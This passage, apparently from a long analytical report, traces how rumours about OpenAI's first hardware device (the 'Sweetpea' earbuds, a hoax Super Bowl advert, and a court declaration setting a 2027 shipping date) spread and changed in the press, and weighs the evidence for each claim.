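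Cult of Mac reported that Foxconn had lost all its AirPods assembly to Luxshare and saw the project as a way back into earbuds. Wareable reasoned that because Luxshare was a smaller company, the move to Foxconn was a sign that Sweetpea had progressed from prototypes to a planned release. That inference is weak because Luxshare assembles the whole AirPods range and can certainly mass-produce earbuds. Economic Daily's sources had also given a different reason for the move, saying that OpenAI wanted to avoid production in China.

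The September date is hard to reconcile with the claim about the processor. If Exynos was only "most favored" in January, OpenAI had not settled on its main chip eight months before the release. Engineers normally choose the processor well over a year before a product like this goes on sale, because it determines the circuit board, the battery and much of the software. Either Smart Pikachu's information about the chip was old, or September was unrealistic for that version of the device. A September unveiling, with sales months later, would have been easier to achieve.

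Headphonesty found no filing for an OpenAI audio device with the US Federal Communications Commission as of May 2026. The commission must authorise most products that contain a radio before companies can sell them, so a filing could signal an approaching launch. Its absence is only weak evidence against a September release, because many filings become public shortly before a product goes on sale or on the day it is announced.

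The last claim was a "volume projection" of 40 to 50 million units in the first year. SoundGuys interpreted this as production and TechRadar as shipments, but Smart Pikachu did not specify which. The figure also needs to be checked separately against other companies' sales.

### Smart Pikachu's record

The account was known mainly for leaks about Chinese Android phones. A December 2025 article in MacRumors' *Smart Pikachu* archive described its earlier supply-chain details on those phones as accurate. In January 2026, AppleInsider called the account reportedly accurate on Android but found no demonstrably accurate record on Apple.

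Smart Pikachu's older forecasts about Huawei show that an "accurate" account can be right about products but wrong about a launch date. PhoneArena's *Get ready to rumble* reported that the account expected the Mate 70 phones in September 2024. Huawei announced them in late November, so the account was about two months out on the one date that is easy to check. It had also suggested that Huawei's next P-series phones could use a new 5G version of the company's own Kirin chip. They did, but this was a fairly safe guess, since the Mate 60 had already returned Huawei to 5G in 2023.

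The account's claims about Apple had a mixed reception. In the weeks around the Sweetpea post, it wrote that Apple was testing Face ID under the screen of the iPhone 18 Pro, that the iPhone 17e would have a Dynamic Island and an A19 chip, and that Apple was evaluating a teleconverter for the iPhone 18 Pro's camera. A teleconverter is normally an extra lens fitted between a camera and its main lens. Ben Lovejoy, in 9to5Mac's *Leaker makes unlikely claim about improved iPhone 18 telephoto performance*, guessed that the teleconverter claim was "entirely spurious" or a mistranslation.

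This history is little help in judging a leak about OpenAI. Huawei makes tens of millions of phones with much the same set of companies, so someone with contacts at Chinese phone factories can learn about its next phone from many suppliers. OpenAI had never made a device, and many of its hardware staff came from Apple, which trains people in secrecy. Gizmodo said the leaker had shared information on unreleased Apple products, Asianet Newsable said several publications had featured the leaker's Apple leaks, and by February Mohammed was calling the account "renowned". None of these descriptions shows how accurate the leaks were.

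A contact at a parts maker could have known the pebble's shape, the volume forecast and the target date, and Foxconn's planners could have known about a schedule for five products. Neither was likely to know what Ive's team considered most important, or how the custom chip would interact with Siri. Those claims probably passed through more people, and the wording "said to be stronger" is typical of someone repeating a description.

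The range of subjects also suggests more than one informant, or one who combined first-hand knowledge with gossip. Economic Daily had already reported the move to Foxconn. The name Sweetpea, the pebble and the diagram were new, but in January this account was the only source for them. MacRumors' *OpenAI on Track to Unveil First AI Device This Year* (2026) was among the few reports to point out that the 2025 court filings had suggested the device would not be a wearable.

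### The "Dime" follow-up in February

Smart Pikachu revised the story in a new post, which Android Authority's *OpenAI may turn on a Dime* (2026) reported on 6 February. According to the post, Sweetpea's consumer name would be Dime. Memory shortages had made the original design too expensive, so OpenAI would now begin with simple audio-only earbuds in 2026 and release the "phone-like" version later, once parts became cheaper.

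The follow-up removed the 2-nanometre processor from the first product but kept the earbuds. This change resolved the strongest technical objection to the January post, but it also made the leak harder to disprove because the advanced version no longer had a date. For the simpler version, the passages the press quoted gave only a year and did not repeat the earlier September date.

The explanation was partly plausible. Memory prices had risen sharply, and Android Authority noted the irony that AI companies such as OpenAI were among the biggest buyers. But Asianet Newsable, relaying the post, blamed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wrote that the 2-nanometre chip required it. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the large processors in data centres. Phones use a different, low-power type, and earbuds would have no room for HBM. The shortage could still have raised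 Sweetpea's costs indirectly, because the same few manufacturers make both kinds and had moved production towards HBM. The leaker or the reporters seem to have turned this indirect effect into a claim that the earbud itself needed HBM.

Smart Pikachu's evidence for the new name was a recently published patent filing in China. A patent is an unusual place to find a brand name, because patents cover inventions and designs, while companies protect product names with trademarks. The account and Asianet Newsable also took the publication as a hint that OpenAI would soon reveal the device. But patent offices decide when to publish regardless of a company's launch plans, usually about 18 months after filing for an invention and after registration for a design.

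Retellings changed this post too. Smart Pikachu had written of an "advanced SKU later". A SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a version of a product. Mohammed wrote that the first earbuds would run an inferior AI model, apparently because he confused a product model with an AI model. He also gave Dime as the internal name and said it suited a device about the size of the coin, but Smart Pikachu had said it was the name customers would see.

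Two days after Android Authority's article, the name appeared in a fake Super Bowl advert for OpenAI earbuds. Far Out's *OpenAI denounce hoax Alexander Skarsgård Super Bowl advert* described the pebble-shaped case and the slogan "Dime. Almost time". OpenAI called the advert fake. It cannot corroborate the name or design that Smart Pikachu reported, because its makers could have copied both from the leaks.

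## The Davos remark and the Economic Daily report, 19 to 21 January 2026

A week after the Sweetpea leak, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, talked publicly about the company's device. The Axios journalist Ina Fried interviewed him on Monday 19 January in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Lehane runs OpenAI's policy work and has no role in designing its hardware. By 21 January, accounts of an Economic Daily report were also circulating, with a release month and a sales figure. Many outlets merged the interview and the report into one story, which made it seem that OpenAI had confirmed the earbuds.

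### What Chris Lehane said

Lehane told Axios that OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of 2026. He listed devices among the big things coming from the company that year and expected to have news "much later in the year". He did not commit to putting the device on sale in 2026. He said OpenAI was "looking at something in the latter part" of the year and called that timeline "most likely", but added that "we will see how things advance". He would not say what kind of device it was.

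OpenAI had already committed, in the text of its 2025 launch video, to sharing its work in 2026. Lehane only narrowed that to the second half of the year, and then hedged. Executives often avoid firm dates, so his caution does not disprove a September release. But a company that planned to deliver tens of millions of devices from September would have been making large commitments to factories and parts makers by January, and "we will see how things advance" is an odd way to describe such a plan.

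The remark was also compatible with every device then under discussion. Quartz paired it with an older description of a palm-sized personal assistant without a screen, while ARY News' *OpenAI confirms 2026 launch for secret AI device* (2026) paired it with the Sweetpea leak, though Lehane had given no reason to prefer either.

Fried also interviewed Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, at the same event and asked whether OpenAI's device would contain a Qualcomm chip. Amon said "we've been working with them" but left it to OpenAI to talk about the device. His answer neither supported nor contradicted Smart Pikachu's claim that Samsung's Exynos was the favourite for Sweetpea, since Qualcomm might have been working with OpenAI on something else. In April the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that OpenAI was developing a phone processor with Qualcomm and its rival MediaTek,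 according to 凤凰网.

### The Economic Daily story

Saleem, in *OpenAI Says Its First Consumer AI Device*, combined Lehane's remark with the new report from Taiwan's Economic Daily. By Saleem's account, Economic Daily expected OpenAI to launch the device in September 2026 and aim to sell 40 to 50 million units in the first year, with Foxconn probably making it in Vietnam. TechSpot gave the same account and described the September date as a global release. Shibu (2026), in *OpenAI Just Gave a Big Clue to What Its Secret Consumer Hardware*, repeated the date and the sales target on 22 January.

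The three articles credit the newspaper but do not say where it got its information or whether it cited Smart Pikachu. When TrendForce relayed the newspaper's earlier report on Foxconn, it did note that the newspaper was citing sources.

It is unclear how much Economic Daily wrote about Sweetpea. Saleem and TechSpot took the codename and the chip from the earlier leak, then used the newspaper for the date, the volume and the factory. Both wrote that the newspaper was describing "the device", while Shibu wrote that it was describing "the earbuds". If the newspaper avoided the codename and discussed OpenAI's first device in general, the English articles made its report look more like a confirmation of Sweetpea than it was.

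One clue to the original report is a 21 January post by Dan Nystedt, a Taiwan-based commentator on the technology industry. Nystedt (2026) wrote that media were reporting the September date and the volume "citing OpenAI chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane", but Lehane had given neither. A Taiwanese article may have begun with his remark and gone on to the leaked details, and Nystedt may have attached Lehane's name to all of it in his short summary. This is a guess, because Nystedt did not name the newspaper.

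Taiwan's Economic Daily (經濟日報) can also be confused with the mainland's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), whose Chinese title contains the same words for "economic" and "daily". National Business Daily, not Economic Daily, published the November 2026 report on Luxshare, which 财闻 relayed with a shipping date at the end of the year.

### Did the newspaper confirm the leak?

Nearly everything in the newspaper's report was already public. Android Authority had published the September date on 12 January, the day of Smart Pikachu's post. Beebom's *OpenAI Wants to Replace Your AirPods With ChatGPT-Powered Earbuds* and The Decoder had both reported the 40 to 50 million units when they covered the leak. Economic Daily itself had named Foxconn around New Year, with production in the United States or Vietnam. Wareable's *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam* had also linked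 Sweetpea to Vietnam. The only new detail was that the newspaper now apparently considered Vietnam more likely than the United States.

The newspaper could plausibly have known more than it copied. It specialises in the companies that would build such a device, and it had reported the move to Foxconn before Smart Pikachu linked that company to Sweetpea. Its reporters could have called a contact at Foxconn who roughly confirmed the leaked numbers. Newspapers often check rumours this way before printing them, and they may not mention the call.

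Given the order of events, the two sources may also have repeated each other's claims. Economic Daily named Foxconn first. Smart Pikachu, who follows the same industry, may have taken that detail from the newspaper and added a date and a volume, which Economic Daily may then have taken from Smart Pikachu. Each would have seemed to support the other, although nobody had checked either part of the story with a new source.

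A match between two reports is good evidence only if the second reporter was unlikely to produce it by copying. The point can be put in numbers, with inputs chosen purely for illustration. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the newspaper would simply repeat the leak, whether or not it was true. In the remaining 20% of cases it would ask its own source, who would give the same figures half the time if the leak was true and 5% of the time if it was false. The chance of a match is then:

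- 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90 if the leak was true;
- 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81 if the leak was false.

The match is only about 1.1 times as likely under a true leak as under a false one, so it is very weak evidence that the leak is true. If the chance of copying were 10% instead, the probability of a match would be 0.55 under a true leak and 0.145 under a false one, a ratio of almost four. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the newspaper got the numbers, which the articles that relayed its story left out.

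None of the three English articles contains details that would have pointed to separate evidence. A reporter with a source at the assembler might have learned the factory's name, the month trial production would start, or the number of units Foxconn had to make each week. A parts maker might have given a forecast for one component, from which the reporter could work out the number of devices. Even a slightly different range, such as 35 to 45 million, would have suggested separate evidence, because two people who see different documents or talk to different managers rarely report identical round numbers.

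Public records could also have supported the story independently. A supplier might have told its shareholders about a large new audio order for 2026, or OpenAI might have applied to a regulator for approval of a wireless earpiece. The closest was the Luxshare executive's remark in August about a foreign AI company's product, but it pointed to results in 2027 and fits neither Foxconn nor a September 2026 release. Economic Daily's report therefore adds little to the leak beyond showing that a newspaper with good industry contacts thought the claims worth printing.

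### How the claim changed as it spread

Outlets had begun altering the rumour before Davos. Smart Pikachu had written that Foxconn "has been told to prepare" for five devices, without saying who told it. Beebom added that the instruction came from OpenAI. On 13 January LatestLY also wrote that OpenAI had "instructed" Foxconn, though it attributed this to reports. OpenAI was the obvious candidate, but naming it made an anonymous rumour about a supplier sound like a known decision by OpenAI.

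After the interview, some outlets soon reported the planned unveiling as a launch. ARY News put "OpenAI confirms 2026 launch" in its 20 January headline, although the article's first sentence correctly described a plan to reveal the hardware. It added that Lehane's timeline aligned with reports of a release around September, but the timeline would have fit a release planned for any month from July to December equally well. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI had confirmed its first device would launch that year. Quartz accurately reported the plan to unveil the device, but then applied Lehane's words "most likely" to a release date.

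Axios made the same change to its own reporting. Its first article stated that Lehane had not committed to sales in 2026. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) reported him as saying that the device was "scheduled to be released" in the second half of the year, though it kept his caution about the timeline. A writer relying on the second article would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. 9to5Mac read the original more carefully and concluded in *OpenAI teases hardware unveil this year* that OpenAI might show the hardware in 2026 without shipping it.

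In a smaller exaggeration, Saleem, TechSpot and Shibu all wrote that Lehane had called the device one of OpenAI's top priorities. Axios reported only that he had listed devices among the year's coming attractions. "Priority" suggests that the device would get staff and money ahead of other projects, which Lehane did not say in the remarks Axios published.

The source given for the volume figure changed as it spread. Smart Pikachu had called it a "volume projection" without saying who made it. Saleem's article, citing Economic Daily, described it as OpenAI's target. His headline began "OpenAI Says" and ended with the expected sale of up to 50 million units, implying that OpenAI had announced the number. Nystedt's post then attributed it to Lehane. The brokerage app LongPort carried the post to investors under the heading "AI Gossip", with a disclaimer at the end.

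Nystedt also changed the period that the shipment figure covered. The first twelve months after a September 2026 release would run to the end of August 2027 and include the 2026 Christmas season. Nystedt wrote that shipments would reach 40 to 50 million "in 2027", which leaves out the launch months but includes Christmas 2027. Nystedt may have used "2027" as shorthand for a first year that falls mostly in 2027, but neither the leaker nor, as far as the English summaries show, the newspaper had made that forecast. The year 2028, which also appears in some accounts, comes from Smart Pikachu's post, where it was the deadline for Foxconn to be ready for five devices, not a date for the first one.

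On 22 January, Thairath Online's *OpenAI Plans First Hardware Launch in 2026, Expected to be AI Headphones* (2026) cited Axios as the source for the Sweetpea headphones. Axios's report on the interview had mentioned an earpiece only as one of the possibilities Lehane would not discuss. Axios did not describe Sweetpea until 23 January, when it put the name under a heading about rumours and said it was unclear whether the device was a pin, earbuds or something else. Thairath Online also wrote that the device's chip would perform AI functions without the cloud, while Saleem, describing the same leaked processor, wrote that the device would rely heavily on the cloud.

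Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, published the most confident version. A timeline in its *OpenAI Consumer Device* stated that Foxconn had been "confirmed as manufacturing partner" in January, but the only agreement OpenAI had announced with Foxconn covered data-centre hardware. Introl gave the 40 to 50 million units as the initial production target and cited a TrendForce article of 2 January. That article was about the manufacturing order and appeared ten days before Smart Pikachu published the figure. Introl also said the earbuds were the size of an iPod Shuffle, which other outlets had reported as the size of the pen.

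Introl's article has 43 footnotes and looks better researched than most of the news stories, but the footnotes mainly cite other articles that repeated the same few claims. Those claims trace back to one interview and a handful of unnamed sources.

Some coverage distinguished the leaks from what OpenAI had confirmed. Forrest's *OpenAI commences pivot to AI hardware*, written for the market research firm Futuresource Consulting, attributed the codename to supply-chain leaks and noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the volume. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT earbuds may be coming in 2026* warned that OpenAI had not confirmed any name, specification, price or launch date.

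### What 40 to 50 million units would mean

The outlets counted different things. SoundGuys wrote of production, Forrest and Tom's Guide of shipments, and Saleem and TechSpot of sales. Production is the number of devices built, shipments usually means deliveries to shops and distributors, and sales, strictly, are purchases by customers. In a new product's first year, production is normally the highest of the three, because the company has to fill warehouses and shelves before anyone can buy. For example, a factory could build 40 million devices while customers bought 25 million.

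Making 40 to 50 million units in a year would have meant an average of about 770,000 to 960,000 a week. Each Sweetpea would have had two earpieces and a metal pebble, so the factories would have needed to make 80 to 100 million earpieces. Factories start slowly while engineers fix faults, and demand peaks before Christmas, so output in the busiest weeks would have had to exceed a million units.

Apple's AirPods are the natural comparison, since the leak described Sweetpea as a replacement for them. AirPods sales are commonly put at 60 to 70 million pairs a year, though Apple does not publish the number. The research firm Canalys estimated that Apple shipped about 18 million wireless earbuds in the first quarter of 2025. That is consistent with the common figure, since four such quarters would make 72 million, but the estimate included Apple's Beats brand, and shipments vary with the season.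 To make 40 to 50 million pairs in its first year as a hardware company, OpenAI would have needed to produce between 57% (40 million against 70 million) and 83% (50 million against 60 million) as many as Apple sold.

SoundGuys put the volume in "flagship smartphone territory". Introl wrote that it approached Apple's early iPhone production, but the figure is far higher. Apple sold about 6 million of the first iPhone in a little over a year, and its annual iPhone sales first reached 40 million in the 2010 financial year. The table compares the Sweetpea figure with those for several products that were new to buyers. The AirPods figure is an analysts' estimate, and the AI glasses figure, from Amon's interview with Axios, covers all manufacturers.

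| Product | Period | Approximate units | Sweetpea's 40 to 50 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | First five quarters, 2007–08 | 6 million | 7 to 8 times |
| iPad | First four quarters, 2010–11 | 19.5 million | 2 to 2.6 times |
| AirPods | 2017, their first full year | 15 million | 2.7 to 3.3 times |
| AI glasses | A year, as of January 2026 | 10 million | 4 to 5 times |
| Humane AI Pin | First months of 2024 | 10,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 times |

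Apple sold slightly less than half of 40 million iPads in the first year, although it already had its own shops, years of manufacturing experience and millions of loyal customers. The AI Pin is a less useful benchmark than the size of the gap suggests, because Humane was a small startup selling an unfamiliar object that also required a monthly subscription. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 in the first year, far below the target attributed to OpenAI.

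Amon's forecast for AI glasses gives the Sweetpea figure more support. He expected the annual rate to rise from about 10 million to 100 million in 2026 or 2027. If he was right, people would be adopting AI wearables fast enough to make 40 million earbuds less surprising. But Qualcomm supplies chips for many such products and gains when manufacturers plan for rapid growth. His forecast also covered the whole category, which had been on the market for several years and included products from Meta and many other companies.

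### The case for the figure

Earbuds are easier to sell in large numbers than a pin or an AI companion for the desk. People already know what earbuds are for, and they replace them when the batteries wear out or one goes missing. Tom's Guide put shipments of wireless earbuds at hundreds of millions a year. In a market of 300 million, OpenAI would have needed a share of about 13% to 17%, which would be remarkable for a newcomer but not impossible. Buyers who were disappointed by the assistant could still have used the earbuds for music.

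OpenAI also had a direct way to reach buyers. Shibu compared the volume with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users; 40 to 50 million units would equal 5% to 6% of that number. An ordinary earbud maker has to pay for advertising and shelf space, but OpenAI could have shown the product in an app those users already opened every week. It could also have sold the earbuds cheaply to anyone who took out a long subscription. Forrest agreed that the user base was a potential advantage but warned that early adoption was not guaranteed.

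The forecast of 40 to 50 million devices in the first year also fit the ambitions of OpenAI's management. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Altman had told staff he wanted to ship 100 million devices, at least twice the forecast, faster than any company had shipped that many of something new. Forrest concluded that the volume, if true, implied a mass-market strategy instead of a limited pilot. However, Altman's remark is as consistent with a false rumour as with a true one, because anyone inventing a plausible OpenAI forecast in January 2026 would have known to make it very large. TechNode (2025) had already reported a target of 100 million for a screenless smart speaker, so reports had given large figures for more than one version of the device.

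If the figure was genuine, the best explanation is that it described capacity. A company negotiating with an assembler has to say how large an order might become so that the assembler can prepare enough production lines, moulds and testing machines. OpenAI could have asked Foxconn to show it could build 50 million units while planning a firm first order of 5 million. A manager at a supplier would have seen a "volume projection" of 40 to 50 million, the phrase Smart Pikachu used. Headlines that presented the number as expected sales would then have changed its meaning.

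### The case against it

The number has serious problems as a sales forecast. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are a poor measure of potential buyers, since most of them pay nothing. Many of those non-paying users live in countries where $200 is a large share of a month's income, or already own earbuds that can reach ChatGPT through a phone. The Information reported that about 35 million people were paying for ChatGPT in mid-2025. OpenAI would have needed to sell more earbuds in a year than it then had subscribers, at a price equal to many months of the cheapest US subscription.

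Apple's and Samsung's earbuds also work unusually well with their makers' own phones. Forrest argued that OpenAI would have to displace these companies with unique features while still working smoothly with Apple's and Google's systems. He described an alternative, an earpiece that could run its own models and work without a phone, which would be much harder to build. Shibu argued that people would have to find the AI valuable enough to carry and charge another device.

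OpenAI also had no shops, repair network or experience of handling returns. If 3% of 40 million pairs came back with faults, it would have to replace 1.2 million. Retailers and mobile operators could have taken on part of this work, but agreements with them would have involved thousands of people in many countries, and the January reports mentioned no such agreements.

The financial risk would have been large even for OpenAI. According to the leak, Sweetpea's parts would cost about as much as a phone's. At an assumed $150 a unit, the parts for 40 million devices would cost $6 billion, and OpenAI would have to commit much of that before knowing whether people wanted the device. Companies entering a new business normally start with a smaller batch and order more if it sells. Tom's Guide called the production figure ambitious for a first-generation product.

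Each device would also have brought running costs that AirPods do not. If 40 million owners each talked to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day, that would be 400 million minutes of speech. At the $0.05 a minute that OpenAI later charged developers for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, it would be worth $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year. OpenAI's own cost would be lower than its price to developers, and some of these conversations would have moved from the phone app. Still, a launch that successful would have required much more computing capacity when AI companies were already competing for it.

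A first-year capacity ceiling of 40 to 50 million is therefore believable, but actual sales on that scale would have been unprecedented among the products in the table. The January reports do not show whether Smart Pikachu had heard about capacity or sales, or whether the number came from OpenAI. After Smart Pikachu's account changed in February from the phone-like Sweetpea to simpler audio-only earbuds, Wccftech repeated the January figure, though a cheaper product with different parts would have needed a new forecast.

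## The fake advert, the court filing and the first speaker report, February 2026

As the Super Bowl ended on 8 February 2026, a Reddit post seemed to offer footage supporting the earbud rumour. The writer posed as a frustrated employee whose advert for OpenAI's first device had not run, and appeared to leak the finished advert by accident. OpenAI quickly disowned it. The next day the company told a federal court that it would not ship any device for at least another year, and on 20 February The Information reported that the first one would be a smart speaker.

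### The advert with the orb and earbuds

The film showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing silver earbuds that wrapped around the ear and tapping a shiny object. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) called the object a reflective puck, while Far Out took it to be the earbuds' case. Business Insider's first report, *A Reddit poster claimed to leak a shelved ad*, used the name "Dime" for the orb, whereas Smart Pikachu had used it for the earbuds.

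OpenAI did run a Super Bowl advert that night, for its coding tool Codex, as Fortune (2026) noted. Viewers could not tell whether it had replaced another advert. OpenAI was also publicly quarrelling with its rival Anthropic, whose adverts mocked the plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Made-up headlines about late changes to OpenAI's advert were already circulating on X before the game.

The film then spread through several well-known verified accounts, including Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian's, according to Business Insider's *An OpenAI ad hoax mystery just got a new twist*. Thousands of posts on X mentioned the supposed advert, and some drew more than 100,000 views.

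Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the story "fake news", and a company spokesperson, Lindsay McCallum Rémy, called it "totally fake". These denials alone were weak evidence, since a company might also deny a real leak. Better evidence came from people who examined the material around the film. Lawler (2026) collected this evidence for The Verge in *OpenAI's supposedly 'leaked' Super Bowl ad with ear buds*.

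Archived pages showed that a year earlier the Reddit account behind the original post had belonged to someone seeking clients for a bookkeeping business in Santa Monica. The technology commentator Max Weinbach published an email from about a week before the game asking him to promote a post about an OpenAI hardware teaser with Skarsgård. The sender had apparently sent him $1,146.12. Gillian Follett, a reporter at the trade publication Ad Age, said that a headline circulating under her name was fake. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, described a fake website built to support the same story.

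The campaign approached at least three people besides Weinbach, all of whom make videos and posts about technology. They told Business Insider that a marketing agency called BrandWorks had contacted them in early February and promised them money for posts on a Super Bowl campaign, supposedly run with OpenAI, that would tease a new device. This does not establish who commissioned the film, because the agency may have been working for an unnamed client or may itself have been misled.

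Skarsgård's representatives said that he really had starred in the film, and sent Business Insider a short clip from the shoot. Many viewers would have guessed that he was AI-generated. Marketing Brew also confirmed with a press representative that the footage was genuine (*About that AI Bowl*, 2026). As of 11 February it was still unclear who had made the film. Someone had hired a famous actor, made or bought props and paid for publicity, which is a lot of money and effort for a prank. It may have been a stunt to promote another product, but none of these accounts establishes a motive.

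The Sweetpea leak had prepared people to believe the fake advert. The film showed roughly the metal pebble and behind-the-ear pieces that articles had described since 12 January, and business readers had seen the codename in Shibu's article. Chris Lehane had said in January that OpenAI was on track to unveil a device in 2026, and had mentioned the second half of the year. A Super Bowl advert would have come earlier than that, but the game would have been a natural place to introduce a mass-market product. Fifteen of that night's 66 commercials were for AI companies or used AI in production, according to a count cited by Marketing Brew, so one more would not have looked odd.

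The timing of the name is harder to explain. Android Authority reported Smart Pikachu's "Dime" post on 6 February, but the email to Weinbach shows that the campaign was under way several days earlier. The film's makers could have added the slogan at the last minute after reading the leak, or they could have chosen the name themselves and Smart Pikachu could have picked it up from their campaign. Smart Pikachu credited a Chinese patent filing, and no published evidence links the leaker to the film. Still, the second possibility is a reason to give Dime even less weight than Sweetpea, which was public almost four weeks before the game.

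Even after the denials, iDrop News' *Jony Ive's OpenAI Hardware Delayed to 2027 Amid Trademark Battle* (2026) mixed the rumour with the hoax. It reported that the advert was fake, but also wrote that OpenAI's device was "reportedly code-named 'Dime' or 'Sweetpea'". By then OpenAI had given a court information that contradicted the leaked release date.

### Peter Welinder's declaration of 9 February

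On 9 February, OpenAI filed a motion to delay a hearing in the iyO lawsuit. A temporary restraining order already barred the company from using the name "io" for products similar to iyO's. iyO wanted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would apply while the case went on, and Judge Trina Thompson was due to hear the request in April. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026), OpenAI asked her to move the hearing to January 2027 and leave the restraining order in place until then.

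Peter Welinder, a vice president and general manager at OpenAI, supplied the facts behind the request. He said the first hardware device "will not ship to customers before the end of February 2027", according to Complex's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Designed by Johnny Ive May Be Coming Sooner*, which quoted Business Insider. He also said OpenAI had not yet created any packaging or marketing materials for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027* noted that Wired reported the same date from the filing.

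The third statement, which Thompson later quoted at length, was about the name. Welinder said that OpenAI had reviewed its product names after completing its purchase of io in July 2025, and had decided not to use "io" or "IYO", however capitalised, to name, advertise, market or sell any AI hardware. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dated that decision to early February 2026, days before the motion.

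If Welinder's statement about marketing materials was correct, the advert could not have been OpenAI's, because a finished Super Bowl commercial is marketing material.

Welinder's declaration deserves more weight than a leak because he gave his name, was senior enough to know the plan, and risked prosecution for perjury if he knowingly lied. The opposing lawyers could also demand documents and question him under oath. Smart Pikachu risked little by being wrong, and outsiders could not check who had supplied the information or what that person had seen.

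Welinder promised only that OpenAI would not sell the device before a certain date. OpenAI could guarantee this because it decides when to start selling, though no company can guarantee that a new device will be ready by a certain day, since a part may fail or a factory may fall behind. OpenAI could therefore release the device a year after Welinder's date without making his statement false.

OpenAI had reason to stress a late date. An injunction is meant to prevent harm that money could not repair later, and iyO would suffer less from waiting if no competing product was close to sale. The date also made the proposed timetable look reasonable, because a hearing in January 2027 would still come before the first delivery. This gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI chose a cautious date, since it lost little by telling the court February even if its engineers hoped to finish in January.

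It is much less plausible that OpenAI was hiding a September launch. The company would have had to either give up the Christmas season or break its word to a judge who was already restraining it. iyO, whose own product is an earbud, would have noticed a rival earbud as soon as it went on sale. Hiding the launch would only have delayed one hearing by a few months.

Welinder spoke of the "first hardware device" without naming a type, so his statement was broader than Tang Tan's 2025 declaration, which described a single prototype. If OpenAI had sold earbuds in September 2026, they would have been its first device, whatever else it was planning. The table compares the earlier claims with the date Welinder gave.

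| Claim | Can it be true if Welinder was right? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sells Sweetpea from September 2026 | No | Any device sold then would be the first |
| OpenAI releases simple audio-only earbuds in 2026, as Smart Pikachu wrote in February | No, if "release" means sale | The same date rules them out |
| OpenAI unveils a device in the second half of 2026 | Yes | He spoke only of shipping to customers |
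| OpenAI makes 40 to 50 million units in the first year | Yes | A first year of sales would begin around March 2027 or later |
| OpenAI sells earbuds as a second or third product | Yes | He gave no date for later devices |

The gap between an unveiling and a sale can easily be that long. Apple showed the first iPhone in January 2007 and began selling it at the end of June. OpenAI could similarly have presented its device in autumn 2026 and shipped it in March 2027. The lack of packaging in February did not rule this out, since a company can demonstrate a prototype before its packaging exists. Complex correctly noted that the filing left it unclear whether OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026.

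Much of the coverage described the date as a delay. MacRumors wrote that OpenAI's stated goal had been to ship the device before the end of 2026. OpenAI's public commitments had been weaker. In the launch video, OpenAI promised to share work in 2026, Ive said in November 2025 that a device would be available in less than two years, and Lehane declined to promise sales in 2026. A first delivery in March 2027 would have been consistent with all three. The date was later than the leaks had suggested, and perhaps later than internal targets.

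iDrop News went further and wrote that the delay "stems from" the trademark lawsuit. The motion did come out of the lawsuit, but the statements quoted from it did not blame the lawsuit for the date. A dispute over a name can force a company to reprint boxes, and OpenAI had no boxes yet. Complex made a different mistake when it called the end of February a "shipping target", which turned the earliest possible date into a planned one.

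### The later course of the iyO case

OpenAI did not get its postponement. It had also proposed that iyO agree to end the restraining order, because OpenAI no longer wanted the name. iyO refused, arguing that the offer gave no real assurance for the future, and filed its motion for the injunction on 20 February. On 13 March it added Tan as a defendant.

At the hearing on 14 April, Thompson asked why a company that had given up the name would try to delay a ruling on it until about a month before its hardware might go on sale. She called this "a red flag", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's 'io' Move Is 'Red Flag' in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026). If OpenAI's promise about the name was insincere, it could have waited for the restraining order to end and then revived "io" in time for the launch. But this theory works only if the launch really was planned for early 2027, so it doesn't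 support a September sale.

iyO had also found eight trademark applications, covering computer hardware, from a company called Weynorth Limited. The marks closely resembled iyO's and the one in the 2025 launch announcement. When iyO asked for documents about them, OpenAI's side objected without saying whether it had any connection with Weynorth. On the day of the hearing it told the judge for the first time that the applications had been abandoned four days earlier. Thompson refused to consider this because it came too late.

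She granted the injunction on 23 April. Under the rule she applied, a defendant who voluntarily stops a disputed practice must make it "absolutely clear" that the practice will not return, and Welinder's declaration did not meet that standard. Her doubts were about the name, and she did not question the shipping date in her order.

Judge Thompson also did not settle what the device was. OpenAI repeated that its first product would not be an in-ear device, and argued that nobody could say the two companies' goods were alike because it had not announced what its product would do. Thompson said this added no new evidence and kept to the earlier finding that the goods were related. iyO's expert reported that 62.3% of survey respondents confused the two brands, or 24% after he allowed for the confusion in a control group. OpenAI objected that the survey had left out the names OpenAI and ChatGPT,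 and that more than 35% of respondents lived in households earning under $50,000 a year, which made them unlikely buyers of a $999 earbud. Thompson counted the survey only slightly in iyO's favour.

The case could still produce better evidence about OpenAI's plans than any leak. iyO complained that OpenAI had answered 92 requests without handing over any documents. OpenAI replied that it had confirmed there were no documents about any device that it would sell or advertise under the name "io". That answer wouldn't cover documents about a device with a different name. As of April, the two sides were due to exchange evidence until 4 December 2026 and meet the judge again on 17 December. But courts often let companies keep unreleased designs under seal, so the public may not learn much.

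### The smart speaker with a camera

The day iyO filed its motion, The Information published Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu's *OpenAI Plans to Price Smart Speaker at $200 to $300* (2026), the most detailed account of OpenAI's device plans up to that point. It reported that OpenAI had more than 200 people working on a family of devices. The first would be a smart speaker, possibly followed by smart glasses and a smart lamp.

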